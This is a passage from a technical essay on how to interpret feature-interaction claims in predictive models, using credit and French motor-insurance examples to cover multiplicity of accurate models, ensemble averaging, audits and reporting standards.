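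The claim that a pair of features interacts in the data is about the function that generated the outcomes, and the model is only evidence for it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives a single-feature example of a model that relies on a feature unrelated to the outcome. Let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, and let the outcome be unrelated to both. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts zero on all real data, but scrambling x₁ triples its squared error, so x₁ appears important. The same construction works for interactions. The model x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ predicts zero on every real row, even though x₁ and x₃ interact in it.

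Testing the claim that an interaction makes accurate prediction possible requires removing the interaction, letting the rest of the model adjust, and measuring how much accuracy is lost. In the worked example, removing 2x₁x₂ reduces accuracy much less when a close copy of x₁ can take the place of x₁, so in that case the interaction is real but much less necessary.

| Claim | Detectors use different definitions | An equally accurate model lacks the interaction | A second model does not reproduce it |
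|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output is non-additive in this pair | Ambiguous until the analyst states one | No effect | No effect |
| The pair interacts in the data | Ambiguous until the analyst states one | Leaves the claim open | Weakens the claim |
| Accurate prediction requires this interaction | Ambiguous until the analyst states one | Refutes the claim | Weakens the claim |

The credit and insurance examples differ on whether interactions are needed to match the accuracy of boosted trees. On the FICO credit data, additive models are as accurate as boosted trees, so no interaction is necessary for that level of accuracy. On the French insurance data, adding all 36 pairs to the additive model closes about half of its gap in test loss with the boosted trees. Interactions as a group therefore account for part of the trees' advantage, but this does not show that any particular pair is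 indispensable.

### Distrust, choice, averaging and audits

Li and colleagues argue that interactions taken from a single model "may not be trustworthy", because an accurate model may have learned the wrong ones and other accurate models may use different ones. These are reasons to doubt claims about the data and about which interactions a model needs to be accurate, but they don't show that an analyst has misdescribed the model.

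One of their illustrations compares a linear model with a neural network that performs equally well but contains interactions. Under the definition, whether a model contains interactions depends only on the function it computes, so the two models must give different outputs for some inputs. They might differ only for inputs that never occur. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ on data without negative values. An interaction of this kind has no effect on current customers but could matter if new data include negative values.

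Rudin and colleagues are more optimistic about this multiplicity because, when many models predict equally well, people can choose one that is easy to check or that meets a requirement such as fairness. They describe a tool that displays 1,365 good decision trees for recidivism data for users to choose from. For noisy tabular data, they recommend first measuring the accuracy of a black-box model and then trying to match it with an interpretable one, starting with sparse additive models. Pairwise terms can be added later if needed. A model with explicit pairwise terms can be a neural network instead of a classical GLM, and Wüthrich (2025) proposes one whose interaction effects an actuary can inspect directly.

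This is good advice for choosing a model, but it cannot settle whether an interaction exists in the data. Choosing the additive FICO model removes interactions from the lender's decisions, but they may still exist among borrowers. An additive model can also be less accurate. On the French data, an additive tariff would have a clearly higher loss than boosted trees and would underprice new B12 cars. Two models that are equally accurate on current data may also differ after the mix of customers changes. Rudin and colleagues themselves stress that the usual case for trusting a model with good test performance assumes that the distribution stays the same.

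Averaging many models is another possible response. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Cooper and others in which averaging over resampled datasets produced models that were already fair on standard fairness benchmarks, but that result does not concern interactions. An averaged model's residual table is the average of the individual models' tables. If each of K tables consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise with energy s², averaging keeps the whole shared pattern and reduces the noise energy to s²/K. For example, two equally strong tables with a reproduced share of 3% average to a table with about half the energy of either one. Averaging therefore weakens patterns that only one model learned, but it does not remove errors that the algorithm produces in every model.

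An analyst who averages models has to do so on the scale used to measure interactions. Suppose two models both predict a claim rate of 0.10 when neither x₁ nor x₂ is present. The first doubles the rate when x₁ is present and ignores x₂. The second triples the rate when x₂ is present and ignores x₁. Neither model contains an interaction. Averaging their predicted rates gives 0.10 with neither feature, 0.15 with x₁ alone, 0.20 with x₂ alone and 0.25 with both, so the interaction contrast on the log scale is −0.18. Averaging the log-rates instead would give a contrast of zero. On either scale, the ensemble is a new model, and its interactions do not explain a decision that one of its members made.

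One can also argue that an audit should ignore other models. A driver who asks about a premium, or an applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan, needs an account of the model that made the decision. Rudin and colleagues warn about explanations that blame a refusal on factors A and B when something else caused it, and evidence from other models would not make such an explanation more accurate. An interaction that changed the decision belongs in that account even if it fitted noise.

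But many audits also examine whether the company needed to use that interaction, and a comparably accurate model without it is directly relevant to that question. Rudin and colleagues make the same point about fairness, since a search of the good models can show whether a fairer one of similar accuracy exists. Retraining also limits an audit, because an account of one network's interactions may not apply to its replacement. Wüthrich notes, for example, that insurance prices from neural networks depend on the random seed.

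### What to state with an interaction claim

Readers can interpret an interaction score only if they know how the analyst obtained it. Vehicle age × brand in the first split of the French data shows the necessary details:

| Item | In this example |
|---|---|
| Model and output scale | Boosted trees (XGBoost), log claim rate |
| Reference values | The other features keep their distribution in the data, and the analyst averages over them |
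| Index | Square root of interaction energy, 0.151 |
| Tolerance | None, because nobody searched a Rashomon set for this pair |
| Range or replication | A second model from the same algorithm, trained on other policies from the same portfolio, reproduced 78% of the pattern |

The first three items are enough for a claim about the model alone. A claim about the data also needs the last item, along with the algorithm and the source of the second sample. An analyst who reports a range instead needs to state the tolerance, the reference model, the class of models and the search method, because each of these can change the range. For a claim that accurate prediction requires the interaction, the report should give the test losses of the best models found with and without it.
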